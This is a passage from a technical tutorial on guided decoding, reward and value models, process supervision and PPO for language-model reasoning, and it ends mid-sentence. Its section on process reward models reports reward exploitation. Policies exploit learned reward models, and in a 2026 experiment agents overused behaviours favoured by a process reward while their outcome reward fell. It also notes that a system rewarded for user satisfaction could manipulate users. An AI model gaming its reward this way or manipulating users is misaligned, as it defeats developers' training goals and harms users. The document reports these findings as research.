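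Two earlier methods used ordinary values. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate value model, called a prefix scorer, to estimate the expected reward if a frozen language model completes the response. At each position, the decoder multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of its estimated value divided by $\beta$. This rule exactly solves an objective that considers one token at a time and assumes that the frozen model will write the rest. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than the one for complete responses. They also tried sampling several blocks of tokens and keeping the block with the highest value. This reached the same reward as choosing among complete responses, with up to ten times fewer candidates.

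Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) independently developed a similar method in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. Estimating a value for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so value-augmented sampling estimates values only for the $k$ tokens most likely under the frozen model and gives all the others the average of those $k$ values. On a summarisation task with 7-billion-parameter Llama models, GPT-4 rated the method's summaries above those of a PPO-trained model about 60% of the time. The method roughly tied with generating 128 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward, and used less than a sixth of the computation. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) still uses the top-$k$ shortcut.

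Whether the choice of value function matters depends on the rewards. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two branches. The left branch always earns a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the reference policy earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so the branch's ordinary value is 0.05. Controlled decoding favours the left branch, more strongly as $\beta$ falls. The soft value of the right branch, however, is already about 0.14 at $\beta = 0.5$ and approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches zero, because a policy that can choose its next step can take the path that earns 1.

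This particular reversal can't happen when every reward is 0 or 1. If $p(s)$ is the probability that the reference policy completes $s$ correctly, then

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log\!\left(1 + p(s)\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)\right),$$

which rises whenever $p(s)$ rises. Soft and ordinary values therefore put partial solutions in the same order, but they can disagree greatly about how strongly to favour the better ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, soft values raise the odds of step B over step A by a factor of 4.5, so B's probability becomes 66%. Ordinary values raise the odds by $e^7$, or about 1,100, and B's probability becomes 99.8%.

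On a hard problem, ordinary values instead favor the better step too little. Suppose one step leads to success in 1% of completions and another in 0.1%. Ordinary values raise the odds of the better step by a factor of only 1.09, while soft values raise them by a factor of 9.6.

### One target for training and search

Training and search can both aim at the same best policy, $\pi^*$, if they use the same reference policy, reward and $\beta$. Training can build the reweighting into the network's own probabilities, after which the model can generate responses without using $V^*$, while search applies the reweighting during generation.

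Korbak and colleagues describe this in Bayesian terms. The reference policy is a prior, the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ represents the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Fine-tuning fits a network to the posterior, while decoding methods are meant to sample from it. This view is useful because it separates two kinds of failure, a wrong target and a method that doesn't get close to the target.

Exact token-by-token search takes far too much computation. If the decoder considers 20 candidates for each of 2,000 tokens and estimates each soft value from 100 rollouts, it needs four million rollouts to write one solution. Searching over longer steps doesn't solve this, because, as *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) notes, there is no direct way to sample such steps exactly from the reweighted distribution. One approximation draws several candidate steps from the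 reference policy and picks one at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a higher probability.

A learned value model can replace most of the rollouts. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) used one to guide models whose weights they couldn't change. Their program runs several attempts at a task in parallel and resamples them at certain points, which tends to duplicate the attempts with high estimated values and drop the others. With exact soft values, the results would approach samples from $\pi^*$ as the number of attempts grew. But they trained their model to predict ordinary values because this was simpler and used fewer resources, and they accept that this introduces some bias. They report that on simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting alone and, with enough computation at test time, also beat GRPO, a training algorithm that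 compares several responses to the same prompt.

Training can avoid a separate value model because the formula for $\pi^*(s \mid x)$ can be solved for $V^*(s)$. If a trained policy has reached $\pi^*$, the change in its probability of writing $s$ determines $V^*(s)$, up to a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Choi and colleagues use this relationship to train a policy on partial solutions without a value model.

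### Decoding with Q♯

Q♯ applies the token-level formula during decoding. Its value model takes the prompt, the response so far and a candidate next token, and predicts the rewards that the reference policy would receive if it continued from there. For maths problems, this prediction is just the probability $p$ of a correct answer. The decoder converts $p$ into a soft value with the formula above and uses it to reweight the token. Since $p$ doesn't depend on $\beta$, one trained value model works for any $\beta$.

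The value model has to be accurate on the partial solutions it will score during guided decoding, including some that the reference policy would rarely write. To collect training data, Q♯ therefore generates the beginning of each solution with the current guided policy, up to a random point. The reference policy then finishes the solution, so the outcome is still a fair sample of what $V^*$ measures. Zhou and colleagues found that two rounds were enough.

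Zhou and colleagues first tried the path-star graph, starting from a model that still performed at chance after next-token training. REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes rewarded responses more likely, left accuracy at chance or below, as did RPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The related method DPO reduced accuracy to zero. Q♯ and controlled decoding both came close to 100% without changing the frozen model, which is further evidence against Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim that no search procedure could rescue such a model. We can conclude less about PPO, because Zhou and colleagues report no result for it on this puzzle.

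Their maths experiments used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. A 1-billion-parameter value model guided 8-billion-parameter Llama models, with $\beta = 0.1$. The table shows accuracy with one response per problem, and the divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reference policy and benchmark | Unguided | Controlled decoding | Q♯ |
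|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% (6.39) | 78.4% (2.65) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% (7.43) | 85.1% (3.67) |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% (15.27) | 27.1% (7.14) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% (26.8) | 46.7% (8.69) |

Q♯ was slightly more accurate than controlled decoding in every row and stayed much closer to the reference policy. We would expect the difference in closeness if ordinary values reweight easy choices too strongly. The accuracy gap is harder to attribute, because controlled decoding as originally published also differs from Q♯ in using a fixed dataset and a squared-error loss. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, replacing Q♯'s loss with squared error lowered accuracy by one or two points, and omitting the second round of data collection lowered it by about one.

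The same small value model also raised the much larger Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1% on MATH, and a 3-billion-parameter value model raised it to 64.1%. The gains for Llama 3 70B were only about one percentage point. None of these comparisons included a model trained with PPO, so they don't show whether guided decoding is better than outcome training on maths.

The gains are also far smaller than the formula would allow with exact soft values. At $\beta = 0.1$, the success rate on a problem that the reference policy solves once in a thousand attempts should rise to about 96%. Raising the success rate on a problem from 41% to nearly 100% requires a divergence of only 0.89, but Q♯ moved Llama 3.1 8B by 3.67 on GSM8K and gained 2.2 points. Errors in the value model's predictions apparently prevented most of the possible improvement.

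## Reward models and value models: what each predicts and how it is trained

Q♯'s value model is one of several kinds of model that evaluate solutions. Researchers call them verifiers, reward models, value models or critics, and sometimes use several of these names for the same network. What a model predicts and which labels it was trained on matter more than its name.

### Four ways to score a solution

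A *programmatic answer checker*, such as the program that looks for 77 in the prime-number example, produces the outcome reward $R(x,y)$ directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek used checkers for maths and code to train its reasoning models. A maths checker needs the correct answer in advance, so it is useful in training but not when a user poses a new problem.

A *reward model* takes a finished response, without the correct answer, and predicts the score the checker would return. That score is already fixed at 0 or 1, so a prediction of 0.6 reflects only the model's uncertainty.

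A *value model* reads a partial response $s$ and predicts the expected outcome if a stated policy $\pi$ completes it:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}[R(x,y)].$$

Here 0.6 can be exactly right, because the outcome is still open.

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines it as an estimate of whether a step is "useful or correct", which are two different properties. A step is correct if what it states is true and follows from what came before. It is useful if it tends to lead to the right answer, so a model that estimates usefulness is estimating the value of the state after the step. Models that estimate either property are called process reward models.

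### Where the scores disagree

If a solver writes 280 in the counting problem and later corrects it to 252, the solver still earns an outcome reward of 1. The value just after the mistake is the fraction of continuations that correct it.

Another solver correctly counts the numbers with a 7 in each of the three positions, but then always adds the counts without subtracting the overlaps. Just before the addition, the value is 0 even though every line so far is correct, because this solver never reaches the right answer.

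*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a model reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning. The model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. It correctly found that he uses six a day, but then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and answered 12.

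| Case | Outcome reward | Value just after the step | Step correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, later corrected | 1 | fraction of continuations that repair it | 0 |
| Correct step the solver can't build on | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Faulty step, right answer | 1 | probably close to 1 | 0 |

The first case has become more important as models have learned to revise their work. DeepSeek found that its model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often in its reasoning during training with outcome rewards. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a solution, then labelled every step from there on as incorrect, including any correction. A model that learns these labels perfectly will give a low score to a solution that goes wrong, recovers and ends correctly. This scoring is a poor way to find the right answer, though it may suit a teacher who wants to show students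 a clean solution.

### Value depends on who finishes the solution

The state after step A has a value of 0.2 for our example model. A stronger model that nearly always accounts for the overlaps might complete 90% of those solutions correctly, so the value would be 0.9 even though the text and the checker are the same. The ranking of the two first steps can also change, since a model that handles overlaps well but often makes subtraction errors could do better after A than after B.

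A value model trained on one policy's continuations can therefore give inaccurate estimates in a search that uses another policy. PPO's critic has the same problem as the policy changes during training. The correctness of a finished answer or a step doesn't depend on the policy, but a model that predicts correctness may still be less accurate on a new policy's unfamiliar responses.

### Training on preferences

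Some qualities, such as helpfulness, have no answer to check. Developers instead collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better. If $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, the standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The loss depends only on this difference, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. The scores can rank responses, but they aren't probabilities of being correct.

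DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model, V3, compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order to reduce bias towards either position. DeepSeek then kept the pairs with a clear difference and ensured that the preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall. It trained the safety reward model on individual responses labelled safe or unsafe.

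### Training on final outcomes

With a checker, every finished response has a label $R$ of 0 or 1, and the reward model can learn to predict it by classification or regression:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = -\big[R \log r + (1-R)\log(1-r)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = (r - R)^2.$$

The same labels can train a value model. The training program copies the final outcome to every token of the response, and the model makes a prediction at each token. Among 100 rollouts on the counting problem, about 70 begin with step A, and about 14 of those are correct. If they all use the same wording for A, the labels at the end of that step are 14 ones and 56 zeros. Both losses are lowest when the model predicts 14/70, or 0.2, which is the correct value for the policy that generated the rollouts.

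These labels require only the rollout and the check, but they are noisy. When the true value is 0.2, each label is either 0 or 1, so the labels have a standard deviation of 0.4. The same partial response rarely appears twice, so the model has to learn its value from similar ones.

### Averaging over continuations

Sampling $N$ continuations of a partial response and recording the fraction that succeed gives a less noisy label. With eight continuations, the standard error of the label after step A falls from 0.4 to 0.14.

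The number of tokens to generate rises quickly. Suppose a solution has ten steps of 30 tokens each, and each continuation also brings the full solution to 300 tokens. Sampling eight continuations from the end of every step then takes 10,800 tokens, compared with 300 for the original solution.

### Learning from later predictions

*Temporal-difference* learning uses the value model's own prediction at the next token or step as the target:

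$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}} = \big(V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big)^2.$$

The training program treats $V(s_{t+1})$ as a fixed number and uses the real outcome at the end of the response. This works because the value of a state is the average of the values of the states that might follow it.

Suppose a quarter of the continuations after step A mention the overlaps and then succeed 65% of the time, while the others succeed 5% of the time. The average is still 0.2. The targets are now 0.65 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, and their standard deviation is 0.26 instead of 0.4. But if the model wrongly predicts 0.25 for the continuations that ignore the overlaps, its prediction for step A will move towards 0.35. Using a model's own predictions as training targets is called bootstrapping. PPO usually combines it with observed outcomes through generalised advantage estimation.

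| Source of the label | Cost | Noise | Bias as an estimate of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference between two responses | one or more judgements per pair | inconsistent judgements | not an estimate of value; may favour length or style |
| Final outcome at every token | one rollout and a check | high | none for the policy that wrote the rollout |
| Average over $N$ continuations | $N$ rollouts per partial response | falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$ | none for the policy that wrote the continuations |
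| The model's next prediction | one rollout | lower | repeats the model's own errors |
| Human judgement of a step | a skilled reader for every step | disagreement among readers | measures correctness, not value |

### The GSM8K verifiers

Much of this work follows the pattern set by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They created GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and used 7,500 of them for training. They first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on human-written solutions, stopping after two passes through the data because further training made its samples less varied.

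The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and Cobbe and colleagues labelled each solution by its final answer alone. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels with a squared-error loss, and found that using cross-entropy instead made little difference. At test time, they sampled 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one that the verifier scored highest.

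A fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters solved about 21% of problems when it gave one answer to each. With a verifier of the same size, it slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters. Cobbe and colleagues compare the gain to making the model 30 times larger. However, generating 100 samples from the smaller model takes roughly three times as much computation as generating one from the larger model, even before the verifier scores them. A 175-billion-parameter model with a verifier solved 55% of problems, according to figures that Uesato and colleagues later compiled.

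Verifiers didn't help when there was little training data. Cobbe and colleagues think the verifiers memorised correct answers before learning to recognise good reasoning. Accuracy rose until about 400 samples per problem and then fell, presumably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

They also compared a verifier that made one prediction at the end of a solution with one that predicted after every token. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but ended up more accurate, while the solution-level verifier soon began to overfit. One possible reason is that predicting the outcome throughout a solution encourages a model to assess the reasoning. However, the solution-level verifier reached a similar accuracy with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. Token-level prediction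 may therefore have helped largely by reducing overfitting.

### Outcome labels and step labels

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether labels for individual steps were worth the extra cost. They used a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the fraction of problems the model answers incorrectly. Trace error is the fraction of correctly answered problems whose solutions contain a reasoning mistake.

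Their final-answer training repeatedly sampled solutions and trained the model on the correct ones. The table compares this with training on human-written solutions. With each method, the model generated 96 solutions per problem, and one was selected by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

| Training | Selection | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
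| Human solutions | majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Final answers only | outcome-trained reward model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Human solutions | outcome-trained reward model | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Human solutions | step-trained reward model | 3.5% | 14.1% |

Final-answer labels were nearly as good as human solutions for getting answers right, but they led to many more reasoning errors. Training against the outcome-trained reward model instead of the final-answer checker reduced the trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though the reward model was not trained on step labels. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a correct step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to maths, where faulty reasoning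 rarely gives the right answer.

The comparison between the two reward models is weak evidence about step labels. The step-trained model started from the outcome-trained model's weights and was then trained on only 1,560 annotated solutions. The human ratings also varied a lot, so the 4.4% rises to 8.3% if only one rater has to find a mistake and falls to 0.6% if both do.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more data. Human labellers produced about 800,000 step labels (positive, negative or neutral) for 75,000 solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark, usually stopping at the first negative step. To make the labels more informative, Lightman and colleagues mostly selected solutions that had the wrong answer but that their current reward model scored highly.

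Their process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. A solution with ten steps at 0.95 each would score 0.60. When the process model chose among many samples from a model based on GPT-4, the chosen solutions were correct for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. An outcome-trained reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, although it was trained on about ten times as many solutions as the process model. On recent exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

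The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained every small model on the same solutions. Models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size. Outcome labels worked better when the large model assigned them than when they came from checking the final answer, probably because the large model rejected many solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

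This is good evidence that knowing where an error occurs is useful. On hard problems most solutions contain a mistake, so learning that a solution is wrong provides little information. Lightman and colleagues argue that the earlier results are consistent with theirs, because Uesato and colleagues compared a small amount of step data with a large amount of outcome data.

By January 2025, a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters had surpassed the 78.2%, scoring 83.9% on the same 500 problems with one response to each. It was trained on outputs from R1, which used no process reward model.

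Both papers also give a safety argument for step labels. Uesato and colleagues point out that a system rewarded for user satisfaction could learn to change what users want so that they become easier to satisfy. If people judge each action on its merits, later changes in the users don't raise the reward for the action that caused them. This argument applies only if the labels measure the quality of each step itself, because a label based on where the step eventually leads is still a form of outcome supervision.

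### Math-Shepherd's automatic labels

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with sampled continuations. For every step in a solution, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight continuations, and a checker compared their answers with the correct one. A step's soft label is the fraction of continuations that are correct, and its hard label is 1 if at least one is correct. *Math-Shepherd* used the hard labels because they fitted easily into ordinary language-model training.

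For a step with value $v$, the probability of a positive hard label is $1-(1-v)^8$.

| State | Value | Probability of a positive hard label |
|---|---|---|
| After step B | 0.90 | more than 99.9% |
| After step A | 0.20 | 83% |
| After a wrong step that the solver repairs 5% of the time | 0.05 | 34% |

Hard labels therefore hide most of the difference between steps A and B, and they mark a third of the wrong steps in the last row as correct. The labels also depend on the 7-billion-parameter model that generated the continuations, but Wang and colleagues used the resulting reward model to score solutions from models with up to 70 billion parameters.

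The labels were still useful. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with PPO, giving a reward after every step. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an outcome-trained reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3% on the same benchmarks.

The gains in selection were less even. When selecting from 256 solutions per MATH problem, generated by a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Math-Shepherd reached 47.0% accuracy, compared with 45.3% for the outcome-trained model and 45.4% for a majority vote. On GSM8K, its lead over the outcome-trained model was less than one percentage point.

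Math-Shepherd's labels measure whether a particular model can correctly finish a solution from a given step. Although Math-Shepherd is called a process reward model, it is therefore closer to a value model that makes one prediction per step.

### Token-supervised value models

In *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) get value labels for every token without sampling extra continuations. They sample many solutions to a problem, then label each token with the fraction of correct solutions among those that are identical up to and including that token. If three solutions start with the same tokens and only one is correct, each of those tokens gets the label 1/3. If one wrong solution then diverges, its later tokens get 0, and the tokens that the other two still share get 1/2.

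Lee and colleagues argue that step labels are too coarse for search. If only the last few tokens of a step are wrong, the whole step is labeled 0, and a search may discard a promising beginning. On GSM8K, their model's rate of rejecting correct solutions was 8 to 14 percentage points lower than that of a process reward model trained on automatic labels. The two models' rates of accepting wrong solutions were within one point of each other.

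The improvement over copying the final outcome to every token is harder to explain. Suppose $m$ solutions share a beginning, with outcomes $R_1, \ldots, R_m$ and average $\bar{R}$. For any prediction $V$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^m (R_i - V)^2 = m(\bar{R} - V)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^m (R_i - \bar{R})^2.$$

The last sum doesn't depend on $V$, so with squared error and the same solutions, the best prediction is the same for both kinds of label. Averaging first can still help by making each training batch less noisy, but only until a solution differs from all the others. After that point, its average is just its own outcome.

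The measurements are consistent with a modest benefit of this kind. With the new labels, the typical error in predicted values fell from 0.281 to 0.258 for one Mistral model and from 0.247 to 0.241 for another.

### DeepSeek's case against process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels don't scale. Finally, a policy trained against a learned reward model will exploit it, and retraining the reward model takes resources and complicates the process.

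The last reason applies to any learned reward model, and DeepSeek also avoided outcome-trained ones for reasoning tasks. It says process reward models are good at ranking finished responses and can assist guided search, but that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were small for the extra computation. It adds that its own failure with them doesn't prove that the approach can't work.

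Other researchers had similar trouble. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried several ways to divide responses into steps and score them, including rules and language-model judges. None helped on either of two datasets, at any of three model sizes. The few plausible signals were specific to one type of problem. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes process reward models as hard to train, and proposes step-level advantages that don't need one.

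*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write an analysis of a solution, then label each step and predict whether the solution is correct. The reward depends only on the prediction for the whole solution. Checking the steps carefully tends to improve that prediction, so training can reinforce careful checking without step labels. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 3,200 solutions scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. It scored higher than every other trained process reward model in the comparison but lower than o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024.

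This weakens DeepSeek's objection about labels, but not the one about exploitation. ProcessBench uses fixed solutions, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones and may find some that the reward model misjudges. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two methods that address exploitation more directly. PRIME derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on the policy's latest rollouts. Posterior GRPO rewards good reasoning in programming tasks only when the finished program is correct.

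*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) shows the danger and a possible remedy in experiments with agents that edit video. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agents probably overused behaviours that the process reward favoured, such as inspection and reflection, and 44.1% of their attempts were cut short, compared with 0.3% under outcome rewards alone. When the researchers instead reduced the weight to zero during training, the agents performed about as well on three of the four types of task as with outcome rewards alone. On the fourth, their score improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 for outcome rewards alone.

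## Proximal policy optimisation step by step

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a policy on its own responses. In each iteration the policy writes a batch of responses, and a checker or reward model scores them. The training program then adjusts the weights so that tokens that led to better results than expected become more likely. PPO needs a rule for turning rewards into weight changes, a critic to make those changes less noisy, and a limit on how far one batch can move the policy.

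### The policy gradient

Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with weights $\theta$. The gradient of the expected reward is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. For one prompt $x$,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. It turns a sum over every possible response into an average over the responses that the policy writes, which sampling can estimate. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a rollout of $n$ tokens contributes

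$$R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The REINFORCE algorithm updates the weights with this estimate. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so the program that checks the answer doesn't need to be differentiable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives this as the reason policy gradients work with physical robots, black-box simulators and reward models trained on human preferences.

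*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the method to supervised learning in which the labels are the actions the policy took, weighted by how well they turned out. With rewards of 1 and 0, the comparison is nearly exact, because the update raises the log-probability of the correct responses and gives the wrong ones no weight. This is like training on solutions filtered for correctness, except that the policy generates new solutions after each update.

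### Why the estimates are noisy

Suppose that the counting-problem model has one adjustable weight, the log-odds of opening with step B, and that its completions stay fixed. B starts with probability 0.30, so a small increase $h$ in the weight raises $\log \pi(\text{B})$ by $0.7h$ and lowers $\log \pi(\text{A})$ by $0.3h$. The true gradient is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times (0.9 - 0.2) = 0.147$, so the weight should increase.

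Individual rollouts contribute very different amounts to the update. A correct rollout that opens with B contributes +0.7, a correct one that opens with A contributes −0.3, and a wrong one contributes nothing. The 14% of rollouts that open with A and succeed therefore push the policy towards the worse step, and the update is right only when averaged over many rollouts.

Long responses add to the problem because the same reward multiplies every token's gradient, whether or not the token mattered. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound, proportional to the number of tokens, on the variance of the gradient estimate. The bound assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a limit on the average squared size of each token's gradient. The actual variance may grow more slowly.

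### Subtracting a baseline

The remedy is to ask whether a rollout did better than expected. The program subtracts a *baseline* $b(s_t)$ from the reward before multiplying. This leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the token chosen at $s_t$, because

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

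In the example, $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times (-0.3) = 0$. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument to show that a token's update can omit rewards that came before it. This matters when every token receives a penalty.

The natural baseline is the value function. Subtracting it from the expected reward after a particular action gives the *advantage*:

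$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected reward if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues as usual. The value at the prompt is 0.41, so the advantage of step A is $0.20 - 0.41 = -0.21$ and the advantage of step B is $0.90 - 0.41 = +0.49$. Weighted by their probabilities, the two cancel, as advantages always do.

The average gradient is 0.147 whichever multiplier the program uses, but the noise differs a great deal:

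| Multiplier | Standard deviation per rollout | Rollouts needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.35 | about 570 |
| Reward minus 0.41 | 0.20 | about 180 |
| Exact advantage of the first step | 0.13 | about 80 |

If PPO used the exact advantage, every rollout that opens with A would make A less likely, even if it ends with the right answer. But the exact advantage is unknown, so PPO has to estimate it from sampled rewards and a critic's predictions.

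### Generalised advantage estimation

Each token leads to exactly one next state, so a perfect critic would give the advantage of every token without any noise, as the difference between its predictions after and before the token. With a real critic $V$, this difference is only an estimate, called the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for token $t$, the value of a finished response is zero, and there is no discounting. The alternative is to wait for the outcome and subtract $V(s_t)$ from it. This estimate is affected by the randomness in sampling every later token, but it does not depend on the critic's later predictions.

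*Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) covers the range between the two. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, start from estimates that use the next $k$ rewards and then rely on the critic:

$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = r_t + \cdots + r_{t+k-1} + V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t) = \delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \cdots + \delta_{t+k-1}.$$

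The two forms are equal because the intermediate predictions cancel. GAE takes a weighted average of these estimates, with weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$ on the $k$-step estimate and all the remaining weight on the one that reaches the end of the response. The average simplifies to

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots + \lambda^{n-t}\,\delta_n.$$

A program can compute this in one backward pass, since $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$.

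The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Take a solution that opens with step A, notices the overlaps and reaches 252, and treat it as three decisions:

| Decision | Critic's prediction before | Prediction or outcome after | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open with step A | 0.41 | 0.20 | −0.21 |
| Mention the overlaps | 0.20 | 0.65 | +0.45 |
| Finish correctly | 0.65 | 1 | +0.35 |

The estimated advantage of step A is −0.21 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.10 at $\lambda = 0.5$, 0.53 at $\lambda = 0.95$ and 0.59 at $\lambda = 1$. It rises because a higher $\lambda$ gives step A more credit for what happened later. These predictions are exact, so the later errors average out over many rollouts and the mean estimate is −0.21 at every setting, with less noise when $\lambda$ is low.

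Now suppose the critic wrongly predicts 0.50 after step A. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimated advantage of A is +0.09 in every rollout, so training reinforces the worse step, and more data won't help. At $\lambda = 1$, the average is still −0.21. Relying on the critic reduces noise but biases the gradient when the critic is wrong, which is the bias-variance trade-off. At $\lambda = 0.95$, an error of 0.3 in the next prediction alone shifts the estimate by only $0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.015$. But if the critic were 0.3 too high at each of the next thousand tokens, the estimate would be too high by almost the full 0.3.

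### How fast a final reward fades

In the estimated advantage of a token $d$ positions before the end, the outcome reward has a direct weight of $\lambda^d$.

| Tokens before the end | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 0.999$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 1 |

At $\lambda = 0.95$, the outcome has practically no direct effect on a token 1,000 positions before the end. Nearly all of that token's estimated advantage comes from how the critic's predictions change over the next few dozen tokens. The outcome can still affect the token indirectly by training the critic, but only if the critic learns to tell good partial solutions from bad ones.

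The setting of 0.95 comes from work on simulated robots. In the 2015 experiments by Schulman and colleagues, the best values of $\lambda$ were between 0.92 and 0.98 for balancing a pole on a cart and between 0.96 and 0.99 for walking on two legs. Relying entirely on the next prediction gave poor results. However, the walking robot received a reward for its speed every hundredth of a second, so useful feedback always came soon after each action, whereas a maths solution gets no comparably frequent feedback.

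Developers therefore often use a larger $\lambda$ for long responses. Wei and colleagues describe a rule from an earlier method, VAPO, that sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha n)$ for a response of $n$ tokens. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 2,000 tokens, $\lambda$ is 0.999, and the outcome keeps a direct weight of about 0.14 even at the first token. Increasing $\alpha$ to 1.5 raises that weight to about 0.51.

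### The probability ratio

The policy gradient is correct only for responses from the current policy. After one update the policy has changed, so the program would strictly have to discard the whole batch and sample again. PPO takes several updates from each batch by keeping track of how much the policy has moved since it wrote the responses:

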